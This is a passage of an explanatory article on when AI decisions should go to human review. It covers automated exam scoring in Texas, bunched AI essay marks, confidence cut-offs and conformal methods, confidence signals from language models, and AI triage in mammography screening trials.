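Figures from England, where human examiners mark the exams, support the last point. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), published by the exam regulator Ofqual, reports that 26% of the GCSE marks that schools challenged in summer 2025 rose and 11% fell. The share that rose is similar to the share in Texas, even though people did all the marking in England. The comparison is loose, because an English review usually covers a whole paper and a Texas review covers only the written answers.

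English schools also seem to choose scripts near a boundary. They most often challenged grade 3, one grade below the 4 that students need for many courses and jobs. Although 11% of the marks went down, fewer than 0.1% of the challenged grades did, probably because a script just below a boundary can lose a few marks and keep its grade.

The Texas results for third grade, when children are eight or nine, are harder to explain. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests and scores rose on 85%, nearly 40% of them by four or more points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Districts could get a high percentage by choosing carefully which tests to submit, but four points is too big a gap for an answer on the border between two neighbouring scores. Either the first scores were badly wrong or the second scorers applied a more generous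 standard. The agency could find out which by having people rescore a random sample of third-grade tests without seeing the first scores.

### The court's reasoning and the position in 2026

Several districts sued to stop the state from rating schools on the 2024 results, and they lost in the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in July 2025. *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) held that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state had called testing experts to defend the engine, while the districts had called only school administrators, whose doubts the court did not accept as evidence on a technical question. The judges also noted that about 15.8 million written answers were due back within 21 days, and that the agency estimated scoring them by hand would cost an extra $15–20 million.

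The court was deciding whether the education commissioner had exceeded his legal powers and did not measure the engine's accuracy. The court's remark about who was right is fair, but the agency trains the engine to predict human scores and keeps the human score when the two differ. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, gave the court a better defence of the engine. He testified that it learns from hundreds of scored answers and does better than one more human reader would. If so, a single rescorer's disagreement is only weak evidence that the engine was wrong.

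Texas still used the system in 2026. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) reported that the agency kept that year's high school scores provisional until July so that districts could request rescoring. A separate review later raised scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The Texas Tribune reported that this review covered very short typed answers that the engine had not scored, so the figure doesn't measure the engine's accuracy. A reviewer might give credit for "ferst" where the answer was "first".

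The law that replaces Texas's STAAR test in the 2027–28 school year also changes rescoring. According to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the agency will have to rescore written answers in reading and language arts automatically, at no charge, whenever one more point would lift the student to the next performance level. This effectively creates a one-point review band only on the lower side of each boundary.

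Under this rule, the student with 29 points in the earlier example would get an automatic rescore, but a student who passed by one point because of a generous score would not. An answer that the engine scored four points too low would be rescored automatically only if the student was one point short of a boundary. Otherwise, someone would have to request a rescore.

### AI marks that bunch in the middle

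The Texas engine learns to score answers to each question from human scores. A university that asks a general-purpose language model to mark essays may have no such training data. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team published in May 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Examiners had already marked the essays for real degrees.

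British universities mark out of 100 and divide the marks into bands: a First from 70, an upper second from 60, a lower second from 50, a Third from 40, and a fail below that. The three models' combined mark fell in the same band as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) gives the full analysis. All the models pulled their marks towards about 61, overmarking weak essays and undermarking strong ones.

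| Human mark | Average difference of AI mark from human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above | −11.9 |

Some of this pattern would appear with any second marker. An essay with a very high mark probably had a slightly generous examiner, so another examiner would tend to mark it lower. But the standard deviation of the models' marks was also only 46% to 83% of the human figure, and examiners' generosity or harshness cannot explain that.

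OpRaise concludes that AI is least accurate at the boundaries between Firsts and upper seconds and between passes and fails. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because errors were small on both sides of the boundary at 60 and largest at the two ends of the scale, including for essays far from any boundary.

These errors would be hard to spot without human marks to compare. The models' stated confidence was uninformative, and they gave nearly the same marks when they marked the same essays again. Asking several models didn't help much either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Telling the models not to bunch their marks improved none of them.

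Accuracy also differed between universities, with the combined AI mark off by an average of 5.2 marks at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. In May, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that researchers suspected this was because of the range of grades at each university. Corsi and colleagues later found that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap between those two universities. Most of the gap came from lower accuracy at Manchester Metropolitan on essays with similar human marks. A university therefore can't use another's error figures to set its review band. Errors of 5 to 8 marks are also so large that, with grade boundaries 10 marks apart, a band wide enough to catch most wrong grades would include every essay.

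Results from school exams are more encouraging. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on 32,534 mock GCSE answers, each marked by two examiners. Fox, Samra and Jung work for Medly AI, which set the mock exams. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. In English, the figures were 0.75 and 0.65, on a scale where 1 means identical marks.

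The two studies are compatible. The GCSE models had a mark scheme for each question, and many of the questions were worth only a mark or two. The English result is based on only eight questions. A marker that stays close to the consensus can also score well on average agreement when the examiners' own errors go in different directions, so the average does not show how that marker treats the best and worst scripts. Averages hid errors in another way in a study co-written by William Kay of Cardiff University and covered in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. Overall AI marks reportedly matched human ones fairly well on average, but marks for individual criteria differed considerably.

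### Which wrong grades a boundary band would catch

A simplified example shows how bunching affects a review band. Suppose human marks are correct and an AI marker's only error is to shrink every essay's distance from 60 by 40%. Its mark is 60 + 0.6 × (human mark − 60), so an essay that a human would mark at 75 gets 69. Suppose also that the university sends every essay with an AI mark within 2 marks of a boundary to an examiner.

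| Human mark | AI mark | Correct grade | AI grade | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 69 | First | Upper second | Yes |
| 71 | 66.6 | First | Upper second | No |
| 62 | 61.2 | Upper second | Upper second | Yes |
| 48 | 52.8 | Third | Lower second | No |
| 45 | 51 | Third | Lower second | Yes |
| 35 | 45 | Fail | Third | No |

The band catches the essay worth 75 but misses the one worth 71, although 71 is much closer to the real boundary. Every essay worth 70 to 76 loses its First, and the examiner sees only those worth 74 to 76. At the other end, the AI marker passes every essay worth 27 to 39, all of which should fail, and the examiner sees only those worth 27 to 30. The essay worth 35 gets an AI mark of 45, which is a confident error because it is exactly halfway between two boundaries.

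The band around 60 includes essays worth 57 to 63, all of which already have the right grade. Since AI marks cluster there, these essays could use up much of the review budget. Widening the band to 4 marks on each side would catch all the lost Firsts, but it would cover most of the scale and still miss the essay worth 35.

If the university knew exactly how much the marks had shrunk, it could reverse the calculation and award a First from an AI mark of 66. But AI marks also contain errors specific to each essay, and stretching the scale enlarges those too. Corsi and colleagues found an average error of 6.7 marks when they added a constant to Claude's marks, and 7.6 when they restored the full spread. To estimate the shrinkage, a university also needs human marks for essays from the whole range, which a band around each boundary may not provide.

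OpRaise suggests using AI alongside a human examiner and reviewing an essay when their marks are far apart. In this example, a trigger of more than 5 marks would flag both the 75 and the 35. It would also flag every other essay with a human mark of 73 or more, or 47 or less, whether or not the examiner had made a mistake, because the gap grows with distance from 60. Comparing each gap with the usual gap for that mark would avoid most of these false alarms.

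### Ofqual's position on human review

In England, an exam board could not rely on a review band alone. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper that Ofqual published in January, confirms that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks the regulator's rules. The rules require human judgement in marking and currently also rule out AI as the primary marker.

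Williamson nevertheless considers how AI might work as the primary marker if the rules changed. People could second-mark every answer, second-mark a subset, or only monitor the overall statistics. Having people verify every mark would remove much of the saving. The regulator has yet to settle how much human involvement would be enough for accountability. Williamson also warns that an AI system's confidence may not reflect its accuracy, so a board that second-marked only the low-confidence answers could easily choose the wrong answers to check.

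Ofqual is more supportive of using AI to check human marking. A person still marks every script, so an AI mistake may cause an unnecessary review or leave an examiner's error unflagged, but it cannot change a grade by itself.

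## Letting a model abstain when it is unsure

In selective prediction, a system estimates how confident a model is in its decision and issues the decision only if that confidence meets a cut-off. Otherwise, the system abstains and may send the case to a person, ask for more information, or give no answer. For example, an exam board might second-mark only the answers its AI marker is unsure about.

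The confidence cut-off is separate from the decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.9 leads to "yes" and a score of 0.1 leads to "no", and the model is 90% confident in both decisions. With a cut-off of 0.8, the model would make both decisions but abstain at a score of 0.6, where it is only 60% confident.

### Chow's rule

The right cut-off for abstaining depends on how much harm errors and abstentions do. C. K. Chow derived the rule for setting it in a 1970 paper. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the study of abstention to that paper.

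Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of c. If the model's preferred answer has probability q of being right, the expected loss from deciding is 1 − q, so the model should abstain when 1 − q is greater than c. If checking a case is a fifth as bad as making an error, c is 0.2 and the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.8. For a yes-or-no question, this means abstaining when the model's probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above 0.5, the model should never abstain on such a question, because the expected loss from deciding is at most 0.5.

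The same reasoning works when the two errors have different losses, such as the earlier values of 1 for a false positive and 5 for a false negative. With c at 0.3, leaving a case alone has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 5p is below 0.3, which means p is below 0.06. Flagging has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p is below 0.3, which means p is above 0.70. The model should abstain when p is between 0.06 and 0.70.

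A model can follow the rule without getting every probability right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because the model should decide either way. An error does matter if the model reports 0.96 when the true probability is 0.6, because the model will decide when it should abstain.

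The cost of abstaining can also vary by case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a long contract takes more time to check than a short one. The cost should also include the reviewer's mistakes, which may be more common on cases that are hard for the model.

Many teams have a fixed review budget but no agreed value for c, the cost of abstaining. They can rank cases by the expected cost of letting the model decide, then have it abstain on the highest-ranked cases, up to the number people can check. If the last case that fits has an expected cost of 0.12, c is in effect 0.12.

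### Coverage and selective risk

A cut-off's performance has two measures: coverage, the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that abstains more often can make fewer errors but answers fewer questions.

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 290 errors, suppose the 1,000 cases in the band are the ones with the lowest confidence. Suppose also that 25% of the 500 least confident decisions are wrong, and 15% of the next 500.

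| Abstentions | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 290 | 2.9% |
| 500 | 95% | 165 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90 | 1.0% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 45 | 0.75% |

The first 500 abstentions include 125 cases the model would have decided wrongly. Going from 1,000 abstentions to 4,000 catches only 45 more errors, although people have to check another 3,000 cases. These gains depend on wrong decisions tending to get low confidence scores. If the model abstained at random, selective risk would stay at about 2.9% at any coverage.

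The same cut-off can give very different results with different models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option, on about 1,270 questions. With a cut-off of 0.90, a model called JEV answered 69% of the questions and got 1.7% of those wrong, while Solar Decide Flash answered 59% and got 12.8% of those wrong. A hospital would therefore need to test its own model to know what results to expect from a cut-off of 0.90.

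### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

Suppose a team wants at most 2% of the model's own decisions to be wrong. It has people label cases that the model did not train on, then counts the errors above a proposed confidence cut-off. If 20 of the 1,000 cases above the cut-off are wrong, the measured error rate is exactly 2%, but a model with a true error rate slightly above 2% would do that well about half the time.

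To be 95% sure, the team should accept the cut-off only if it finds 12 errors or fewer. If the true error rate were 2%, it would find so few only about 4% of the time. A smaller sample of 149 labelled cases would also support a 2% limit if it contained no errors. This calculation is known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) applies it to decisions that a system clears without review, then repeats this on many random splits of the data and counts how often the system's error rate exceeds the limit.

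A team that tries many cut-offs and keeps the best one is more likely to pick one that did well by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the cut-offs. With ten cut-offs, each gets 0.5%, and the limit falls from 12 errors per 1,000 to 9.

A cut-off tuned without such a margin can miss its accuracy target. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) set cut-offs for several confidence scores on nine tenths of their data and tested them on the rest. One score with a target of 97% accuracy achieved only 94.2%, so its error rate was almost twice the intended 3%. Their best score met all its targets.

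The guarantee also requires future cases to resemble the labelled ones. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning any ordering of old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. A cut-off set on last year's loan applicants may not work for this year's if the bank has started advertising to students. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their best score to six unfamiliar sets of questions and kept the cut-off at 0.5, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

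The labelled sample must also include cases that the model will decide alone, which are missing if labels come only from the review band. The guarantee covers the average accepted case, so a system can meet a 2% error limit overall while making mistakes far more often on, for example, one language or group of applicants.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right answer. Suppose a team has 99 labelled cases and wants the set to include the right answer 90% of the time. It scores each case by how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

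If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, the fit of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the cases. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the best 90, and the set includes it whenever it does. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets. The 90% is an average over possible samples of labelled cases, so the chance of including the right answer may be somewhat higher or lower with a particular sample.

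The model can decide a case when its set has one answer and abstain when the set has several. But the 90% applies to all cases together, so the model can be wrong more than 10% of the time on the cases it decides. For example, if 400 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases get the set "yes or no", those 400 sets always include the right answer. If 900 of the 1,000 sets include the right answer, the 100 failures must all be among the other 600 cases, and the model is wrong in about 17% of the cases it decides.

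For free text, the set may contain several complete responses. Conformal Language Modeling, a method from 2024, aims to produce a set with at least one acceptable response, but it doesn't identify which response to send. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the choice of error to control matters in language generation.

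Newer methods try to control selective risk directly, which is difficult because changing the cut-off changes both the number of errors and the number of accepted answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every question a score and requiring the average to be zero or less. For a 2% target, an accepted error scores +0.98, an accepted correct answer −0.02 and an abstention 0, so it takes 49 accepted correct answers to offset one error.

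*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) includes a version that adjusts the cut-off after every case, using feedback on the output. This could help when conditions change, but someone has to check whether the accepted answers were right.

### Two cut-offs and a fixed budget

Muric and Minton start from the review budget instead of an error target. Their framework tries many pairs of lower and upper cut-offs, discards those that would send people more cases than the budget allows, and keeps the pair with the best expected result.

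The calculation uses only the scores. An accepted case with a score of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the expected number of false positives, and a rejected case with a score of 0.03 adds 0.03 to the expected number of false negatives. Cases between the cut-offs add nothing because the framework assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

The best review band depends on the measure of success. If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the band should be centred on 0.5. If the aim is a high F1, the best single threshold is half the F1 it achieves. A system with an F1 of 0.90 would have its threshold at 0.45, and its review band would not be centred on 0.5 either.

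Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases, with scores clustered around 0.12 and 0.88, to see how well a system could perform with a limited amount of human review. They tried 900 pairs of cut-offs and ran each pair 100 times. With people reviewing 20% of cases, the best F1 was about 0.93.

The simulated scores imply that, without review, the system would make about 1,180 errors and have an F1 of about 0.88. Reviewing the 2,000 cases closest to 0.5 leaves about 700 errors and corrects only around 470, which is still about twice as many as 2,000 random reviews would correct.

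Muric and Minton also simulated two groups of scores, one mostly near 1 and the other mostly near 0. The second group needed much more review to reach the same F1, because F1 gives no credit for correctly rejecting a case and so tends to be lower when positives are rare. Muric and Minton attribute the difference to less confident predictions, but the two groups are mirror images, so their predictions are equally confident.

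A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions. It is useful for comparing review budgets and finding the point where extra reviews stop being worthwhile, which occurred in all three of Muric and Minton's simulations. Like the estimate for their own system, it assumes the model is well calibrated, so it can't test whether that is true.

### Confidence signals from language models

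A model that sorts cases into two classes usually produces a score, but a language model produces text, so the developer needs another measure of confidence. A common way to compare these measures is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

One source of confidence scores is the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, or piece of text, as it writes. These measure how predictable the wording is, which is related to, but different from, whether the answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch got an AUROC of 0.80 by averaging over the answer alone, but only 0.64 when they included the formatting and explanation around it. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used the model's confidence at the first token of the answer and got an average AUROC of 0.820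 on factual questions for three small models.

A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is, but the reply depends heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five phrases such as "fairly confident", and for a choice between answering and passing. The three results barely correlated. Nearly nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or higher. In the choice task, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they gave a confidence of at least 90.

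It also matters whether a model states its confidence before or after solving a problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics was 0.500 for confidence stated before and 0.791 for confidence stated after.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This can expose guesses, but a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

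Agreement usually did better than stated confidence for small models. In *The First Token Knows*, the averages were 0.793 for agreement in meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence could do better for larger models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.810 for agreement and 0.785 for stated confidence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.749 and 0.851. A developer therefore has to test both signals on the model in question, with enough cases to tell them apart. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals on 50 questions per benchmark and could not separate them statistically on the science questions. It judged none of the three reliable enough to use alone.

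The fourth option is a separate checker. Alves and Vermeersch trained a small checker to predict from a language model's internal state whether its answer was right. They also trained checkers that used only the text, and tested an existing decision model and a second call to the original language model as a judge. The language model correctly answered 81% of the test questions, most of which asked it to find an answer in a passage. The table shows how many answers each method could accept while keeping the accepted answers 95% accurate.

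| Confidence signal | AUROC | Coverage, familiar questions | Coverage, new sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker trained on internal state | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best checker trained on text | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Existing decision model | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

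These methods differ much more than their AUROC scores suggest, because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while meeting a strict accuracy target depends on how many errors are among the most confident answers. On the new questions, the language model itself was right only 65% of the time, which made the target harder to meet for every method. All these results come from one 2-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models, and a larger judge might do better.

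Calibration can be just as misleading. The stated confidence in this test was better calibrated than the internal-state checker. But a model that is right 81% of the time can achieve perfect calibration by reporting 81% for every answer, and then no cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Poor calibration is easier to fix than this. A simple rescaling cut the internal-state checker's average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the same kind of error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that alone doesn't mean the newer model is better at identifying its own mistakes.

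Zhang and colleagues had more success by giving models a record of their past results. Their system finds 50 similar tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share it got right. It also shows the model this record, asks for a new estimate and averages that estimate with the share. The method matched or beat agreement among ten answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. Abstaining on the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

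The method also produced fewer confident errors. Across four sets of reasoning questions, the most confident tenth of answers were 98% correct, compared with 90% when Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by stated confidence and 87% when they ranked by agreement. But the record has to be graded by an independent source. An AI judge that matched the true results 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the models graded their own past work, the record was worse than one with no grades, because they marked their confident errors as correct.

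### How often models guess

A chatbot can also abstain by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines or answers only in part.

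In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

To get error rates for the answers a user sees, we have to combine these figures with the firm's others, which include a net score equal to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The results below are approximate, and we count partial answers as abstentions.

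| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% |

These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on about 57% of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it still has the highest net score because it has fewer such questions. Gemini 4 Argon abstains on half the questions, and only about one in 25 of its answers is wrong. Fable is the better choice of the two if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Argon is better if a wrong answer does more than about three times that much harm.

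A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. One of the lowest rates, 8%, belongs to a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that declined every question would score zero. The test also measures each model at its usual level of caution, so it doesn't show how many errors an operator could remove from Fable's answers by adding a confidence cut-off.

### AI judges that pass on uncertain verdicts

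Developers often use a language model as a judge, for example to decide which of two chatbot replies is better. Selective prediction lets them keep the judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to people. They can estimate the judge's confidence from its token probabilities or from repeated verdicts on the same pair, but *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that neither method gives a guarantee without proper calibration.

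*Trust or Escalate* (2025) and *SCOPE* (2026) both guarantee how often accepted verdicts will agree with human judgements. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* adds a step between judging and abstaining, in which the judge looks up evidence, and it limits the expected share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

A judge that abstains when it is unsure needs confidence scores that vary enough. The judge in Alves and Vermeersch's test gave only 13 different scores to 10,705 answers, so a slight change to the cut-off either had no effect or moved a large group of answers across it.

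Agreement with people is also a limited goal when people disagree. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply and 40% the second, even the best possible judge will agree with a randomly chosen rater only 60% of the time. A well-calibrated judge with a high agreement target should abstain on that pair. A human reviewer could then give a verdict, but another reviewer might well have given the opposite one.

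## Mammography: how many scans need a radiologist

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every scan independently (double reading). If either suspects cancer, radiologists usually discuss the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Screening finds cancer in only 5 to 10 of every 1,000 women, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans. Many countries are also short of radiologists.

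An AI system can score every scan for signs of cancer, and a programme can use the score to decide how many radiologists read the scan. The rules programmes have tried differ most in whether low-scoring scans get two readers, one, or none.

### One reader for most scans

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial decided how many radiologists would read each scan in the AI group. Software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, after first reading the scan without them.

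The final results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
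|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group scored 10, so most women had one reader instead of two, and the number of readings fell by 44%. Radiologists still found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but chance could explain that, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

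Sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but, at these rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and some may be due to chance.

MASAI also removed the second reader for most scans in the AI group while giving radiologists AI scores and marks, and no group had AI support with two readers for every scan. The trial therefore shows that this combination did at least as well as double reading, but it doesn't show that the second reader added nothing. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores hoping to make them more alert on high-risk scans and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. But a low score could also make a radiologist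 overlook a cancer. The lead investigator told AuntMinnieEurope (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that the team is running the same software on the control group's scans to test for this.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a Scottish study that also kept at least one reader for every scan but used a different rule for the second reader. An AI system ran alongside ordinary double reading for 10,889 women and flagged 1,345 scans that the radiologists had decided not to recall. Radiologists looked at these again, in most cases for under 30 seconds. The extra reviews led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Radiologists had already discussed four of those 11 cases at arbitration and decided against recall.

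De Vries and colleagues then simulated dropping the second reader whenever the first reader and the AI agreed that a scan was normal. With the extra reviews included, detection rose by 10.4%, recalls barely changed, and readings fell by 31% if one radiologist handled each arbitration or 19% if three did. The simulation assumes the first reader would be just as careful knowing no colleague would look at the scan.

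### A tag and an alert

In the German study PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, two radiologists still read every scan (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, leaving the rest unlabelled. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans to be normal, an alert called the safety net highlighted the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

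In the AI group of 260,739 women, the alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in this group that the software had tagged as normal. Across the whole study, they found 45 cancers in scans tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800, compared with one in 70 of the other scans.

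The control group had 25 of those 45 cancers, or 0.23 per 1,000, although it had fewer tagged scans. The AI group, where radiologists could see the tag, had 0.13 per 1,000. Those radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 seconds on the rest, so the tag may have made them less thorough. But the numbers are small, and the groups were not randomized.

Radiologists chose which viewing software to use, and a scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. That viewer's worklist already showed the normal tag. Some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious scans. Eisemann and colleagues call this "reading behaviour bias". It moved cancers into the control group and made the AI look worse than it was.

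The team had to change its analysis plan to give more weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether they had the tag. Before this correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. Afterwards they were 6.7 and 5.7, making the AI group's rate 17.6% higher. More than half of the reported gain therefore depends on the correction. It held up in several checks, including one with a fake intervention that should have shown no effect and showed almost none, but it would not have been necessary in a randomized trial.

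### Scans that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. But a calculation like this can subtract only the cancers that radiologists found, and doesn't count any that both they and the software missed.

AITIC, a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, tested such a rule by putting every scan through two reading strategies in parallel (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). One was ordinary double reading. In the other, scans that scored 1 to 7 on Transpara counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because every scan also had ordinary double reading, no woman depended on the software alone.

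The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 228 cancers instead of 198, raising the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also recalled about 220 more women, an increase of 14.8%. The trial had set a limit of 5%, so the strategy missed its noninferiority target for recalls. The reduction in readings doesn't account for the extra work of examining the additional women recalled.

The low-risk group contained at least 11 cancers, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. These were among 24 cancers that ordinary double reading found and the AI strategy missed. The other 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with AI support. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading missed. On these figures, leaving scans unread caused fewer than half of the AI strategy's known misses, and the extra cancers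 it found outnumbered those misses.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. That is roughly one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans, compared with one per 5,000 unread ordinary mammograms. With only 11 cases the ratio is very uncertain, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis would want more evidence before it left scans unread.

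Most of the 11 cancers were subtle. An older study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, found that leaving scans with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have spared radiologists 53% of the scans but missed seven cancers, about a tenth of the total. These misses are more worrying because a panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible. Almost any reader could have corrected these confident errors. Leaving only scans with scores of 1 and 2 unread would have missed no cancers but spared radiologists only about a fifth of the scans.

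| Study | Design | Readers for a low-score scan | Readings | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Observational, 461,818 women | Two, who may see a "normal" tag | Not compared | +18% | −3% |
| MASAI | Randomized, about 106,000 women | One | −44% | +29% | +8% |
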